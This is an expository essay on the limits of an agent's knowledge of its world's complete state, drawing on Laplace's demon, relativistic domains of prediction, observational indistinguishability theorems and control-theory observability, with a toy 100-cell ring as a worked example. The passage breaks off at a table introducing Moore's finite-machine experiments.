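# Can an agent know the complete state of its universe? Locality, limited sensing and the limits of world models

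## What a complete description of the world's state would be

The agents considered here, such as people, animals, measuring instruments and robots, are part of the world they observe. The classic picture of complete knowledge comes from the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), he imagined an intellect that at one instant knows all the forces in nature and the situation of everything that exists, and can analyze these data mathematically. For such an intellect "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the past and the future alike. Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

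Laplace did not expect anyone to become one. The human mind, he wrote, will always remain "infinitely removed" from this intellect, and astronomy at its best gives a feeble idea of it. The passage stands near the start of a book on probability, and van Strien (2014), in *Continuity, Causality and Determinism in Mathematical Physics*, reads it as a defence of that subject: even if everything happens by necessity, people know too little to calculate what will happen, so they need probabilities. Laplace had said something similar in a lecture of 1773. The idea became famous only after the physiologist Emil Du Bois-Reymond popularised it in 1872, as van Strien (2021) recounts in *Was physics ever deterministic?*

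Laplace lists forces and positions but leaves out velocities, although two worlds with every particle in the same place will develop differently if the particles are moving differently. The Jesuit mathematician Roger Boscovich had included velocity and direction in 1758, and van Strien regards his statement as the more careful one. The omission is easy to fix, but fixing it requires a criterion for what belongs in a description of "everything now".

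### State, dynamics, history and observation

The engineer Rudolf Kalman gave such a criterion for control theory, the study of how to steer physical systems. In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963), he described the state as the least information about a system's past that is enough to predict how that past will affect the future. For Newton's particles, positions and momenta pass this test, because how the particles came to have them makes no difference to what happens next. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) applies the same test to machines. If a motor's temperature limits its future torque, the state must include temperature. A proposed state is too small whenever two histories that it describes identically can lead to different futures.

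The *state* of a world is everything about it at one time that, together with its laws, determines what happens next or the probabilities of what could happen next. The *dynamics* is the rule, deterministic or probabilistic, that takes one state to the next. A *history* is a succession of states. An *observation* is what an agent's sensors register. It depends on the state but usually does not reveal all of it. Kalman distinguished a system's outputs, which can be observed directly, from its state, an abstract quantity that nobody measures directly.

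A system can have a state even if its laws involve chance. If a variable holds all the information needed to model the system from now on, earlier history adds nothing. *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* (2020) points out that this is true by construction, for both random and deterministic systems.

The state also has to cover the whole world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of a woman who stays outdoors because Sirius, a bright blue star, has caught her eye. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix that event, because the starlight had not yet arrived. If nothing travels faster than light, fixing the event requires the state of everything within one light-month, and fixing the entire future requires the state of all of space. According to the same entry, the philosopher Jenann Ismael adds that the description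 needs an "and nothing else" clause, a premise that it has left out nothing that could interfere.

Knowing the dynamics is different from knowing the state. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) gives the demon three abilities: he can compute any state's future arbitrarily fast, he knows the true dynamics, and he can determine the true initial state. The paper's Senior Apprentice has the first two abilities but lacks the third. Because her observations are noisy, she can say only how probable each starting state is. Conversely, an agent could have a complete description of a state and still forecast poorly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* describes an agent that knows the true physics and the initial conditions but can work out their consequences only very roughly.

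In a deterministic world, each present state has only one possible future, whether or not any inhabitant can identify that state. Determinism therefore implies little about what inhabitants can find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that determinism and predictability have no logical connection for finite agents inside the world.

### Four demands in one phrase

A *complete state description* is a record that singles out the world's actual state from all the states the laws allow. An agent needs four things to *know* the complete state, and it might have some of them without the others.

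A complete description of the world's state must include every detail, and what counts as a detail depends on which differences count as real. *Ontic State Recovery Through Prediction* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes this dependence explicit by first fixing a set of queries, each of which specifies something to measure. A state is then the complete list of answers, so two configurations that agree on every query are the same state. An experiment obtains a few of the answers. The paper defines query ambiguity as the greatest difference that can remain between two complete lists that share those answers. If it is zero, the answers obtained determine all the others. A description can therefore be complete for one set of queries and nearly empty for another. For example, a table of the air pressure at every weather station leaves out the molecules. Laplace's intellect has to meet the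 strictest version, in which the queries cover everything that affects the future.

It must also describe the present. A flawless record of last year's world is a complete description of a state, only of the wrong one. An agent could bring the record up to date by calculation if the dynamics were deterministic, if the record had omitted nothing and if the agent could finish the sum in time. (Relativity makes "the present state of the whole world" a harder notion than it sounds, a complication that belongs with locality.)

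Correctness is a separate matter from both, since a record can be detailed, current and false.

Finally, the agent must be able to tell that the description is correct. An agent that filled in its record by tossing coins and happened to get every entry right would meet the first three demands, but nobody would say that it knew the state. *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) treats an observer as knowing a property when the observer's record entails that property, and stresses that the record alone does not determine what it entails. To read anything off a pointer, one has to know how the instrument interacted with the object and what conditions the instrument could have started in. Ismael's clause is a problem here too, because adding entries to an inventory of things does not make it evidence that nothing is missing.

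### Observers outside the world and inside it

Laplace gave his intellect no body, location or sense organs. Its data come from no specified source, and storing them takes up no room in the universe they describe. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to contrast an agent outside its environment with one inside it. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind without having to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence, so the action she will take is one of the facts about that environment.

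An *embedded agent* is a physical part of the world it observes and acts on. According to Demski and Garrabrant, such an agent has no clean boundary across which inputs and outputs pass, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. They warn that these four features are entangled. MIRI explains that an agent larger than its environment can hold an exact model of it, think through the consequences of every course of action and, where it is unsure, keep every possible version of the environment in mind. Emmy, an embedded agent, can't do any of this in a straightforward way.

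The change of position matters for all four demands. In the model of Gonda and colleagues an observer's record is a feature of the observer's own physical state, and it comes to carry information about an object only through a physical interaction between the two. The record is therefore part of the state that a complete description would have to cover. (The physicist David Wolpert has proved theorems against Laplace's intellect that start from this kind of inclusion; they belong with self-knowledge.)

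### A ring of 100 cells

A small world can illustrate these definitions. It is a ring of 100 cells, numbered 1 to 100, each holding a 0 or a 1. At each step, all the cells update at once, and each becomes 1 if its two neighbours differ and 0 if they agree. The state is the list of all 100 values, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, there are exactly 100 queries, one for each cell.

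The agent occupies cells 1 to 10. It sees cells 11 and 100 but not the 88 cells from 12 to 99. Its own cells follow the same rule as the rest, and anything it remembers or works out has to be a pattern in those ten cells. We assume that it knows the rule and, for now, the state of its own cells, so anything it still doesn't know is about the world's state, not its dynamics.

Earlier papers have also used worlds of this type, called cellular automata. *Does intelligence imply contradiction?* (2008) uses one as a toy world to study the entities inside it. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), an agent watches a narrow window on an automaton called Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, and cells outside the window affect what appears in it next. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) makes the agent itself an automaton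 running on part of its environment's state. The ring is far simpler than these, and ten cells following such a simple rule could not do much reasoning, so the calculations that follow are done by someone outside the ring who has only the agent's evidence.

### Belief states and Bayes' rule

An agent that cannot see the whole state can still assign probabilities to what the state might be, and revise them as it learns more, even if the state itself does not change. Laplace illustrates this with three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white. Someone who does not know which urn is which gives a probability of one third to drawing a black ball from the third urn. They should raise this to one half if they learn that the first urn holds white balls, and to one if they learn that the second does too.

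*Partial observability* is the condition in which an observation does not settle which state the world is in. A *belief state* is a probability distribution over the possible states, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) uses a more austere alternative, the bare set of states that remain possible, with no probabilities attached. Where there are probabilities, Bayes' rule says how an observation *o* should change the probability of a state *s*:

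P(*s* | *o*) = P(*o* | *s*) × P(*s*) / P(*o*)

Here P(*s*) is the probability of *s* before the observation, P(*o* | *s*) is the probability of the observation if *s* is the true state, and P(*o*) is the overall probability of the observation.

Suppose that every arrangement of the ring's 88 hidden cells is equally likely at step 0, and that cell 10, which belongs to the agent, holds a 0. At step 1 the agent sees a 1 in cell 11. Under the rule, this means that the neighbours of cell 11 differed at step 0, so cell 12 must have held a 1. The probability that it did therefore rises from ½ to (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1. If the sensor misreads one time in ten, the same calculation gives (0.9 × ½) / (0.9 × ½ + 0.1 × ½) = 0.9.

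If the sensor is again exact, the agent can work out the earlier value of cell 99 from the reading of cell 100 in the same way, which reduces the 2⁸⁸ arrangements possible at step 0 to 2⁸⁶. But this is all information about the past. The value of cell 12 at step 1 depends on what cells 11 and 13 held at step 0, and the agent has no information about cell 13. The chance that cell 12 now holds a 1 is therefore ½, as it is for every other hidden cell.

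The agent still knows whether the odd-numbered hidden cells, 13 to 99, contain an odd or an even number of 1s. Each of these cells is 1 exactly when its two neighbours differed a step ago. When their values are added, the earlier value of every even-numbered cell between 12 and 100 is counted twice, so it does not affect whether the total is odd or even. That leaves only the earlier values of cells 12 and 100, and the bookkeeper has both. A similar sum settles the same question for the even-numbered hidden cells. A list of 88 separate probabilities, all equal to ½, would miss both facts, which is why a belief state assigns probabilities to whole states rather than to individual cells.

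### The arguments against complete knowledge

In *Actual Physics, Observation, and Quantum Theory* (2025), the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives five reasons why no real scientist could be Laplace's demon. Two of them, that nobody could do the calculation and that the laws may not be deterministic, count against forecasting but leave open whether someone could know the present state. The other three are obstacles to knowing the present state. Nobody has the data for the whole universe, and there may be logical objections to any part of the universe containing all that data. Horizons limit what anyone can observe. Even a box of gas is too intricate and delicate for anyone to determine its exact state without massively disturbing it.

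Considerations of this kind often arrive in a bundle, as if they were a single objection. They come apart into five arguments that rest on different assumptions, so that any one could fail while the others stood:

- Locality concerns which events can have sent a signal to the place where the agent is.
- Sensing concerns whether the readings that do arrive could tell one state from another.
- Measurement concerns what a physical observer can learn by interacting with an object.
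- Storage concerns whether a part of the world has room for a description of the whole.
- Self-reference concerns a description that has to include the agent that is making it.

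## Locality: what can reach one observer, or all observers together

Sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth, so anyone looking at the Sun sees it as it was eight minutes ago, and nothing on Earth can yet show any change since then. An agent's *past light cone* at a given place and time contains all the events (things that happen at one place and one time) from which a signal no faster than light could have reached it there. *Cosmology* (2014) distinguishes the cone's surface, the events whose light is arriving now, from its interior, whose events could have influenced the agent through something slower, such as a particle from space. Each observer has a different cone, and *Causal structures in cosmology* (2016) points out that an observer's cone changes over time. An agent that waits can learn of more events, though always after a delay.

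Locality may therefore prevent a description from being current, as required. The Sun as it is now lies outside the past light cone of everyone on Earth, but people can calculate its present state from older observations. *Cosmology* calls the result indirect knowledge and notes that nobody can test it directly at the time. The question is when an agent can have enough data for such a calculation.

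### What a region's data can fix

In the ring of 100 cells, influence travels one cell per step. The agent sees cell 11, whose current state depends on the state of cell 12 one step ago and of cell 13 two steps ago. Information from a cell *d* cells beyond the sensor is *d* steps old when it arrives.

The same speed limit applies to forecasts. To forecast one cell *T* steps ahead, the agent needs present data from a stretch of 2*T* + 1 cells, made up of the cell itself and *T* cells on either side. For cell 30 three steps from now, the stretch runs from cell 27 to cell 33. The ring's rule uses only every second cell of the stretch, here 27, 29, 31 and 33, but other rules of this type use them all. Each further step adds two cells, and at 50 steps the stretch covers the whole ring.

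The agent knows the values of twelve adjacent cells, its own ten and the two it sees. These values determine only ten cells one step ahead, because cells 11 and 100 each have a neighbour that the agent can't see. They determine eight cells two steps ahead, then six, four, two and, from the sixth step on, none.

Physicists call this shrinking region the *domain of dependence* of the twelve cells. The physicist Robert Geroch defines it for relativity in *Prediction in General Relativity* (1977). Take a region *S* of space at one instant. An event belongs to the future domain of dependence of *S* if every slower-than-light path to it, traced back as far as it goes, passes through *S*. Anything that could affect the event must have crossed *S* first, so sufficiently detailed data on *S* should determine what happens at the event. A theorem confirms this for electromagnetism. Given the field on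 *S*, Maxwell's equations allow at most one continuation of it throughout the domain. If *S* extends one light-year from its centre in every direction, its data determine what happens at the centre for one year, after which signals from outside can arrive.

The speed limit is what makes this possible. In Newton's mechanics bodies can move at any speed, so a mass from outside the region can rush in at any moment and disturb whatever is there. Even data for all of space would not be enough. Geroch describes two rocket ships that bounce a mass back and forth between them faster and faster, and so drive each other off to infinity in a finite time. Newton's laws also allow the reverse, in which bodies arrive from infinity without having appeared anywhere in the initial data. Laplace's intellect could know every position and velocity in a Newtonian world and still fail to foresee them. (Some limits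 on knowledge hold without any speed limit; they belong with self-knowledge.)

Relativity complicates the idea of a world's state at one time, because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. A *Cauchy surface* takes the place of the present moment, so a complete description of the world's state is a complete description of one such surface. It is a slice through spacetime whose domain of dependence, past and future together, is the whole of spacetime, and no slower-than-light signal could connect any two events on it. Many different slices can qualify, and if the laws are deterministic, complete data on one fix the data on all the others.

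Einstein's equations allow some spacetimes that have no Cauchy surface, and so no slice whose data determine everything. *Determinism and General Relativity* (2020) considers whether physicists should exclude such spacetimes by fiat, derive their exclusion from weaker assumptions, or look for a justification in physics beyond general relativity.

### Data that arrive too late

Even if the data in a region determine an event, there may be no observer who can predict it. In an example of Geroch's, an observer wants to predict an event that lies in the domain of dependence of a small disc of space. The observer sends out many others to record what is happening on every part of the disc and report back. None of them can travel faster than light, so by the time they have all returned, the event is over and the observer can only retrodict it.

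The same thing happens inside the ring. The agent's twelve known cells determine cell 5's value five steps from now, but the calculation needs the present values of cells 100 and 10, each five cells away. Those values take five steps to reach cell 5, too late to predict its value in advance, and no other cell receives both sooner. The bookkeeper can announce the value in advance only by being outside the ring and receiving all twelve readings at once.

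Geroch calls the set of events that an observer could really predict the observer's *domain of prediction*. As McCoy (2015) restates the definition in *Prediction in general relativity*, an event *p* is in the domain of prediction of an observer at *q* if

- *p* is not in the past of *q*, and
- the past of *q* contains a piece of a spacelike slice (space at an instant, roughly) whose data fix what happens at *p*.

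In flat spacetime, also known as Minkowski spacetime, this domain is empty for every observer. Consider an event one second in an observer's own future. At any earlier time, the event's past light cone reaches one light-second further out than the observer's, all the way round. Something could always come in through that rim, and looking further back does not help, because both cones widen at the same rate. Düztaş (2018), in *Classical uncertainty in predicting the future*, gives an example. Physicists release a particle in a gravitational field and use a perfect theory to calculate where it will be. Long before, a distant galaxy emitted a burst of gamma rays, which arrives after they have made their forecast and knocks the particle off course. They could not have allowed for the burst, because no sign of it had reached them. The further ahead they forecast, the larger the region from which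 such a surprise could come. (The growth of small errors in the data is a separate problem, which belongs with prediction.)

Geroch proved that an observer can predict an event in their own future only if the universe is closed. A universe is closed if it contains a spacelike slice that is finite and has no edge, like the surface of a ball.

The agent can forecast further on a closed ring of cells than on an endless line. On a line, the agent's past and the stretch of old data that a forecast requires would both extend one cell further in each direction at every step, so the agent would never get beyond the five steps described above. On the ring, the two directions meet. The farthest cells, 55 and 56, are each 45 cells from the agent, so after 45 steps its past includes the step-0 value of every cell. (The sensors look one cell further out and need only 44 steps.) This earlier slice is complete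 and has no edge through which anything new could enter. If the readings are good enough to recover it, which is a matter of sensing, the bookkeeper can run the rule forward to the present state of every cell and then as far ahead as they like.

Geroch's example from physics is Einstein's static universe, in which space is the three-dimensional analogue of a ball's surface and does not expand. An observer's past there eventually includes all of space at one earlier moment, and the data from that moment determine everything that will ever happen to the observer.

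Closure alone is not sufficient. De Sitter spacetime is a closed universe that expands so fast that light never gets all the way round. In the two-dimensional version that David Malament (1977) describes in *Observationally Indistinguishable Space-Times*, space is a circle, and a light ray covers only half of it in all of time. The ring would behave the same way if new cells kept appearing between the old ones faster than a signal could cross them. Lesourd (2021), in *Observations and predictions from past lightcones*, identifies a condition that rules this out, the absence of null lines. A null line is a light ray that is endless in both directions and has no two events that a slower signal could connect. If a universe has a closed Cauchy surface and no null lines, at least one event in it has an entire Cauchy surface in its past.

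Düztaş makes the stronger claim that no observer in any spacetime with a Cauchy surface can access an entire Cauchy surface, so nobody can predict a future event with certainty. This is wrong for Einstein's static universe and for every universe that meets Lesourd's conditions. The proof assumes that, before any given slice, there are events that a later observer could have heard of and an earlier one could not. In these universes, no such events exist before a slice that is far enough back.

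This is little help to real forecasters. McCoy, citing the philosopher John Earman, says the domain of prediction is also empty in many standard models of an expanding universe. Mark Hogarth used a similar definition in *Predicting the Future in Relativistic Spacetimes* (1993) and concluded that "the prospect of predicting the future looks pretty bleak".

### Knowing that the data are enough

The bookkeeper knew that the ring had 100 cells. Suppose instead that the ring had 100 extra cells between cells 55 and 56, and the bookkeeper didn't know about them. Every reading up to step 44 would have been the same, and the bookkeeper, believing the slice to be complete, could have made a forecast that failed at the next step. It would have had all the data it thought it needed, but not the "and nothing else" clause that Ismael asks for.

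How much an observer's data can fix depends on the shape of the whole spacetime, including the part the observer has not seen. *Is Prediction Possible in General Relativity?* (Manchak, 2008) argues that a definition of prediction should take this into account, and adds a third condition. An event is *genuinely* predictable only if every spacetime that contains a copy of the observer's past also contains a matching copy of the event's past, joined to it in the same way. The condition leaves out spacetimes that are merely parts of larger ones. Under this condition prediction is almost impossible, even in a closed universe. The only events that can pass are those on the boundary of the observer's past light cone, which are about to become retrodictions. For any other event, Manchak constructs a spacetime with the same observed past and a hole that spoils the prediction.

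McCoy rejects all three conditions. Physicists successfully used general relativity to predict the bending of starlight, so a definition that makes prediction impossible is probably wrong. He first challenges the assumption that observers have access to everything in their past. Something, usually light, has to carry the data to them. In an almost empty, flat spacetime, enough light to carry data from every point of a surface would curve the spacetime. In a universe with plenty of radiation, the radiation scatters and some of the information is lost. So nobody could collect complete data on any surface, even one wholly in their past.

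McCoy takes this as a reason for optimism about what an observer can infer. Scientists already fill the gaps in their data about the past by inference, and he thinks they can infer what lies outside that past in the same way. The cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, looks almost the same in every direction. Cosmologists may reasonably infer that it will still do so in 1,000 years, although the radiation that arrives then will come from places nobody can see today. Anyone who rejects this inference should also give up the laws of physics, since evidence from the past can't guarantee that they will hold tomorrow either.

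He replies separately to the spacetimes with holes. The hole in Manchak's proof removes only a thin set of points, while real predictions concern events with some extent. The observer and their double in the rival spacetime would therefore make practically the same prediction and see it come true. A larger hole could spoil a prediction, but no prediction made with general relativity has ever failed for that reason, which is evidence against expecting one.

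McCoy is convincing about prediction as physicists practise it. But his inferences help less with knowing a complete state, because they extend general patterns without settling the details. An astronomer can infer that the background radiation will look much the same in 1,000 years, but not which spots on the sky will then be slightly warmer than others. Similarly, an agent on the ring that has seen about as many 1s as 0s may infer that about half of the hidden cells hold a 1, but it can't tell which ones.

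### Would pooling all observers help?

Observers might overcome the limits of what each can see by pooling their records. Manchak (2025), in *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It*, considers the most generous version of this idea, with an observer at every place and time. He borrows an image from the cosmologist George Ellis, who compares us to an ant on a sand dune in the Sahara that thinks the whole world is sand. An army of ants posted in every city, forest and ocean ought to learn more about the world than that one ant.

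Malament's 1977 paper defines one spacetime as *observationally indistinguishable* from another if, for every event in the first, there is an event in the second whose past has exactly the same structure. An observer anywhere in the first spacetime then has a double in the second who has received the same signals, so the observer cannot tell from what they have seen which spacetime they are in. The relation can hold in only one direction, because the second spacetime may contain observers who have seen something that does not occur in the first.

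In one of Malament's examples, the circular space of two-dimensional de Sitter spacetime is unrolled into an endless line without changing what any observer sees. Light crosses so little of space in either version that no observer, even one who lived forever, could find out whether space is closed. In another example, he builds worlds from two types of slab, A and B, in an endless row. An observer can see parts of at most two neighbouring slabs, so two worlds with the slabs in different orders can look alike to everyone who lives in them. Even if all the observers combined what they saw, they would have only short fragments that fit more than one order.

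He suspected that almost every spacetime is observationally indistinguishable from some other spacetime, and he sketched an argument. The exceptions would be spacetimes with an event whose past is the whole of spacetime. Manchak calls such an event a "God point" because someone there could observe everything that ever happens, including their own future. A spacetime with a God point must therefore allow a form of time travel. One example is a universe described by the logician Kurt Gödel.

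In *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?*, Manchak (2009) proved Malament right. He starts from any spacetime without a God point and builds a different spacetime that contains a copy of every observer's past from the first.

1. Choose an endless list of events *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on, whose pasts together cover all of A. Every spacetime has such a list. The past of any event in A then fits inside the past of some event on the list.
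2. For each event on the list, find a small region outside its past. There always is one, because A has no God point.
3. Take an endless supply of copies of A and number them. Copy 1 will preserve the past of *p*₁, copy 3 the past of *p*₂, copy 5 the past of *p*₃, and so on. The even-numbered copies serve as buffers.
4. Cut a slit in copy 1, in the region outside the past of *p*₁, and cut the same slit in copy 2. Glue the lower edge of each slit to the upper edge of the other. Whatever enters the slit in one copy now comes out in the other, so the slits act as a wormhole.
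5. Join copy 2 to copy 3 in the same way, with a slit outside the past of *p*₂. Join copy 3 to copy 4 with another slit outside the past of *p*₂, then copy 4 to copy 5 with one outside the past of *p*₃, and carry on without end.

The resulting chain is B. The slit in copy 1 is outside the past of *p*₁, so nothing that comes through it can reach *p*₁, and the same holds for the other events on the list. Each listed past therefore remains intact in one of the odd-numbered copies, and so does the past of every event in A. The buffers are necessary because a slit must be in the same place in both copies it joins. If copy 1 led directly to copy 3, the slit would have to avoid the pasts of both *p*₁ and *p*₂, which might leave no room for it.

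B is made entirely of pieces of A, so it also matches A in every small neighbourhood. Any condition that concerns only the immediate surroundings of each point, such as Einstein's equations, therefore holds throughout B if it holds throughout A. An observer can assume that the local laws are the same everywhere and still be unable to tell A from B.

According to Manchak, even the collective data of all possible observers in A do not distinguish the two. This is true if the data consist of a separate record for each event. Someone who also knew how all the records overlap could join them into A. But an observer inside A who tried to do this would have only the contents of their own past, which is already one of the separate records. Malament's paper includes the case of an observer who lives forever in flat spacetime. Every event eventually enters this observer's past, so over their whole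 life they could distinguish flat spacetime from any rival, but they would not have all the data at any one moment.

### Can anything rule out the chain?

Norton (2009), in *The Inductive Significance of Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes*, accepts the theorem but disputes what it means. In his view, it establishes a form of indeterminism: a complete specification of an observer's past does not determine the rest of spacetime. The theorem shows that observers can't deduce which spacetime they live in. They also can't deduce that energy will still be conserved tomorrow, but they have good inductive grounds for believing it. Nobody has seen a wormhole to a duplicate universe, so we can reasonably expect never to see one. If a spacetime with no duplicated regions and one with 27 duplications would look the same, Occam's razor favours the first.

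Norton looks for a justification for these inductions and finds none. Quantum theory gives a radioactive atom a probability of 0.999 of decaying within ten half-lives, so a law supports the expectation that it will decay. Relativity, however, assigns no probabilities to the different ways in which spacetime might continue. The general rule that "what has always been so will always be so" can't justify the inductions either, because it is false. Physicists sometimes argue that spacetime would not stop where it could have continued, but by the same reasoning, all the duplicates that Occam's razor excludes should also exist. Norton calls these inductions "opaque" because rejecting them seems delusional, yet nobody can show what supports them.

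In *Careful with Those Scissors, Eugene!*, Fano and Cinti (2021) argue that the chain is not a physically reasonable spacetime, even though every small piece of it is, because it has features that no physical process produced. They propose an additional condition that a reasonable spacetime must meet and show that Manchak's constructions fail it. Manchak agrees that the chain is artificial, but he uses it to refute the claim that all possible observations would determine the structure of the universe, and an unrealistic example is enough for that. If physicists add a condition on spacetime as a whole to exclude the chain, observation can't justify it, because the observations would be the same whether or not the universe is such a chain.

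Lesourd gives additional assumptions under which a single past light cone can fix the rest of the spacetime. He had already shown that if a universe is closed, has a Cauchy surface and has no null lines, some observer has a complete Cauchy surface in their past. Any rival spacetime that reproduces this observer's past must contain a copy of that surface. If the rival also has no causal loops and no holes, Lesourd proves that the copy is a Cauchy surface for the whole rival. The two spacetimes must then be the same if neither is part of a larger one and initial data evolve uniquely in both.

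It is hard to see how an observer could learn that the assumptions hold, because some of them concern the rival and observation can't establish the absence of holes. Lesourd also applies the theorem to universes that resemble de Sitter spacetime in the distant past and future, but he notes that current data do not support such a past for our own. The ring of 100 cells has a similar limitation. Its complete slice determines everything for a bookkeeper who has been told how long the ring is. Without that information, they can't exclude a ring of 200 cells containing the same pattern twice, with a second agent in cells 101 to 110. The two halves would stay identical at every step, so both agents would have the same readings for ever.

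### Whether the universe had a beginning

Locality also affects what anyone can know about the distant past. In *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe* (March 2026), Linford extends Manchak's theorem to the question of whether all of physical reality had a beginning. He proposes two conditions that a universe with a beginning must meet. First, time must have a consistent order throughout, so that there are no loops in time and none would appear if the light cones were slightly wider. Second, every path that light or a freely falling body could take through any event must end when traced back far enough.

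Linford proves that any universe that has no God point and meets either condition is observationally indistinguishable from one that does not meet that condition. The proof for the second condition uses Manchak's chain. In one of the buffer copies, where changes cannot disturb any listed past, he flattens a small region and attaches an ordinary flat spacetime to it through another slit. Flat spacetime contains paths that extend back forever, so the enlarged chain has no beginning that applies to all of it. Even observers who knew of a singularity in their own past could not infer that everything started with one.

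A critic could object that local conditions in the flattened region differ from those in the original universe, so induction from what astronomers see nearby might count against it. Linford answers with a more careful construction. It starts from the standard models of a uniform expanding universe filled with dust (matter without pressure). In place of a buffer copy, he inserts a model that astrophysicists have long used for collapsing stars, run backwards in time: a ball of expanding dust surrounded by empty space with the geometry found outside a spherical mass. The combination satisfies Einstein's equations and the usual conditions on energy, and some paths in the empty region extend endlessly into the past. The early universe did have pressure, but he argues that a similar construction covers that case.

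This answers the complaint about local conditions. But the new spacetimes are still chains held together by the same slits, so Fano and Cinti can still object that no physical process made them. Norton's induction from never having seen a wormhole also applies to them.

Linford has another argument, which does not depend on chains, against the way some physicists infer a beginning. They argue that each known model of a universe without one is implausible. But many small probabilities can add up to a large one, and there may be models without a beginning that nobody has thought of yet. Even if the known ones together had a probability close to zero, the unknown ones could have a probability close to one. The same reasoning counts against arguing for an eternal universe by eliminating models with a beginning one at a time, and Linford recommends agnosticism.

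## Observability: which states a sensor's readings can tell apart

Within 44 steps, every cell of the ring has had time to affect what the agent sees. But the agent can learn about hidden cells from a reading only if different values in those cells would have changed the reading. Two states are *indistinguishable* if, for every sequence of actions the agent could take, both give the same readings, or the same probabilities of readings when chance is involved. A system is *observable* if someone who knows its dynamics can work out its state from sensor readings over time.

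The ring is observable from the agent's position. The reading of cell 11 at step 1 gave the bookkeeper the value of cell 12 at step 0. The reading at step 2 gives the value of cell 12 at step 1. That value is 1 only if cells 11 and 13 differed at step 0, so the bookkeeper can work out cell 13's value then. Each further step reveals the original value of one more cell on each side. After step 44, the two sensors have supplied 88 readings, exactly enough to determine the original values of the 88 hidden cells. The bookkeeper can then use the rule to calculate the present value of every cell.

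Now suppose an observer can see only cell 11, not even the agent's own cells. The observer can't tell any state from its mirror image, in which cells 10 and 12 have swapped values, cells 9 and 13 have swapped values, and so on round the ring. Cell 11 becomes 1 when its neighbours differ, whichever of them holds the 1, and mirror-image states remain mirror images at every later step. The observer also can't ever learn the starting value of cell 61, directly opposite, even though that cell enters cell 11's past light cone after 50 steps. Changing cell 61 would at each step change both of cell 11's neighbours or neither, so cell 11 would stay the same. Every possible series of readings fits 2⁵⁰ starting states. Seeing cell 10 as well would remove all of this ambiguity.

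### Kalman's rank test

For one large class of systems, a short calculation settles whether the readings are enough. Kalman introduced the concept of observability in 1960, according to IEEE, the engineers' professional association, and his test applies to *linear* systems, in which the next state and the readings are weighted sums of the numbers that make up the present state. If *x* is a column of *n* such numbers, then

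next state = *Ax*, reading = *Cx*,

where *A* and *C* are matrices, or tables of weights. Successive readings are *Cx*, *CAx*, *CA*²*x* and so on. The *observability matrix* O consists of the rows of *C*, *CA*, *CA*², ..., *CA*ⁿ⁻¹, stacked on top of one another. As Hogg (2025), in *Advanced Control Systems*, sets out, two starting states give the same readings exactly when O turns the difference between them into zero. If O has rank *n*, meaning that its rows supply *n* independent equations for the *n* unknowns, only identical states pass that condition and the system is observable. Rows from later readings are combinations of the earlier ones and never raise the rank. An engineer who can't recover the state from *n* readings will not recover it from a million.

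*Output feedback control, Observability and Observer design* (Yadav, 2016) applies the test to an object whose state is a position and a velocity. An example is a cart that rolls freely along a straight track and is measured once a second. Each second its position increases by its velocity, and its velocity stays the same, so *A* has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

- A position sensor has *C* = (1, 0), and *CA* = (1, 1). These rows are independent, so the rank is 2. If the cart is at 3 metres and then at 5, its velocity is 2 metres per second.
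- A velocity sensor has *C* = (0, 1), and *CA* is (0, 1) again. The rank is 1. Every reading repeats the one before, and two carts with the same velocity at different places on the track are indistinguishable for ever.

Yadav adds a sensor that gives only the sum of the two numbers. The rank is 2, so two readings recover both numbers.

Pushing the cart does not help determine its position from the velocity readings, because a known push changes them by the same amount wherever the cart started. Yadav explains that a variable stays hidden if no sensor measures it and it doesn't affect the variables that sensors do measure. A wall at a known point on the track would make position affect the readings, since the velocity would change abruptly when the cart hit it. The system would then no longer be linear. *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability* (Hermann and Krener, 1977) extended the theory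 to non-linear systems.

The timing of the readings matters too. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the example of a particle that swings back and forth while a sensor measures its position. If the sensor takes a reading every half-period, the readings alternate between two points at equal distances on either side of the centre. They are the same whatever the particle's initial velocity, so they don't reveal it. With almost any other interval, the velocity can be worked out from the readings.

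An engineer can estimate the system's state without storing the whole series of readings. The engineer runs a copy of the dynamics alongside the real system and continually corrects it in proportion to the gap between the actual reading and the one the copy predicts. In Yadav's simulation, the sensor reads only position. The object starts at position 1 with velocity 1, while the copy starts at zero for both. With suitably sized corrections, the copy's errors in position and velocity nearly vanish within two seconds. The estimate then stays current as long as the model is right.

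An agent can sometimes know the present state of a system that is not observable. Engineers call a system *detectable* if the parts of the state that the readings do not reveal decay on their own. For example, a heated brick with no thermometer on it will be at about room temperature after a day in a cool room. Anyone who knows the room's temperature then knows the brick's, even though they cannot work out how hot it was at the start.

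### The starting state and the present state

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore found a sharper version of this difference in finite machines that change state when someone enters an input and display a reading in each state. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) describes his experiments, in which the experimenter knows how the machine works but not which state it is in. The experimenter enters a series of inputs, watches the readings, and tries to work out which state the machine started in.

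Four states are enough to show what can go wrong.

| State | Reading | Input *a* leads to | Input *b* leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

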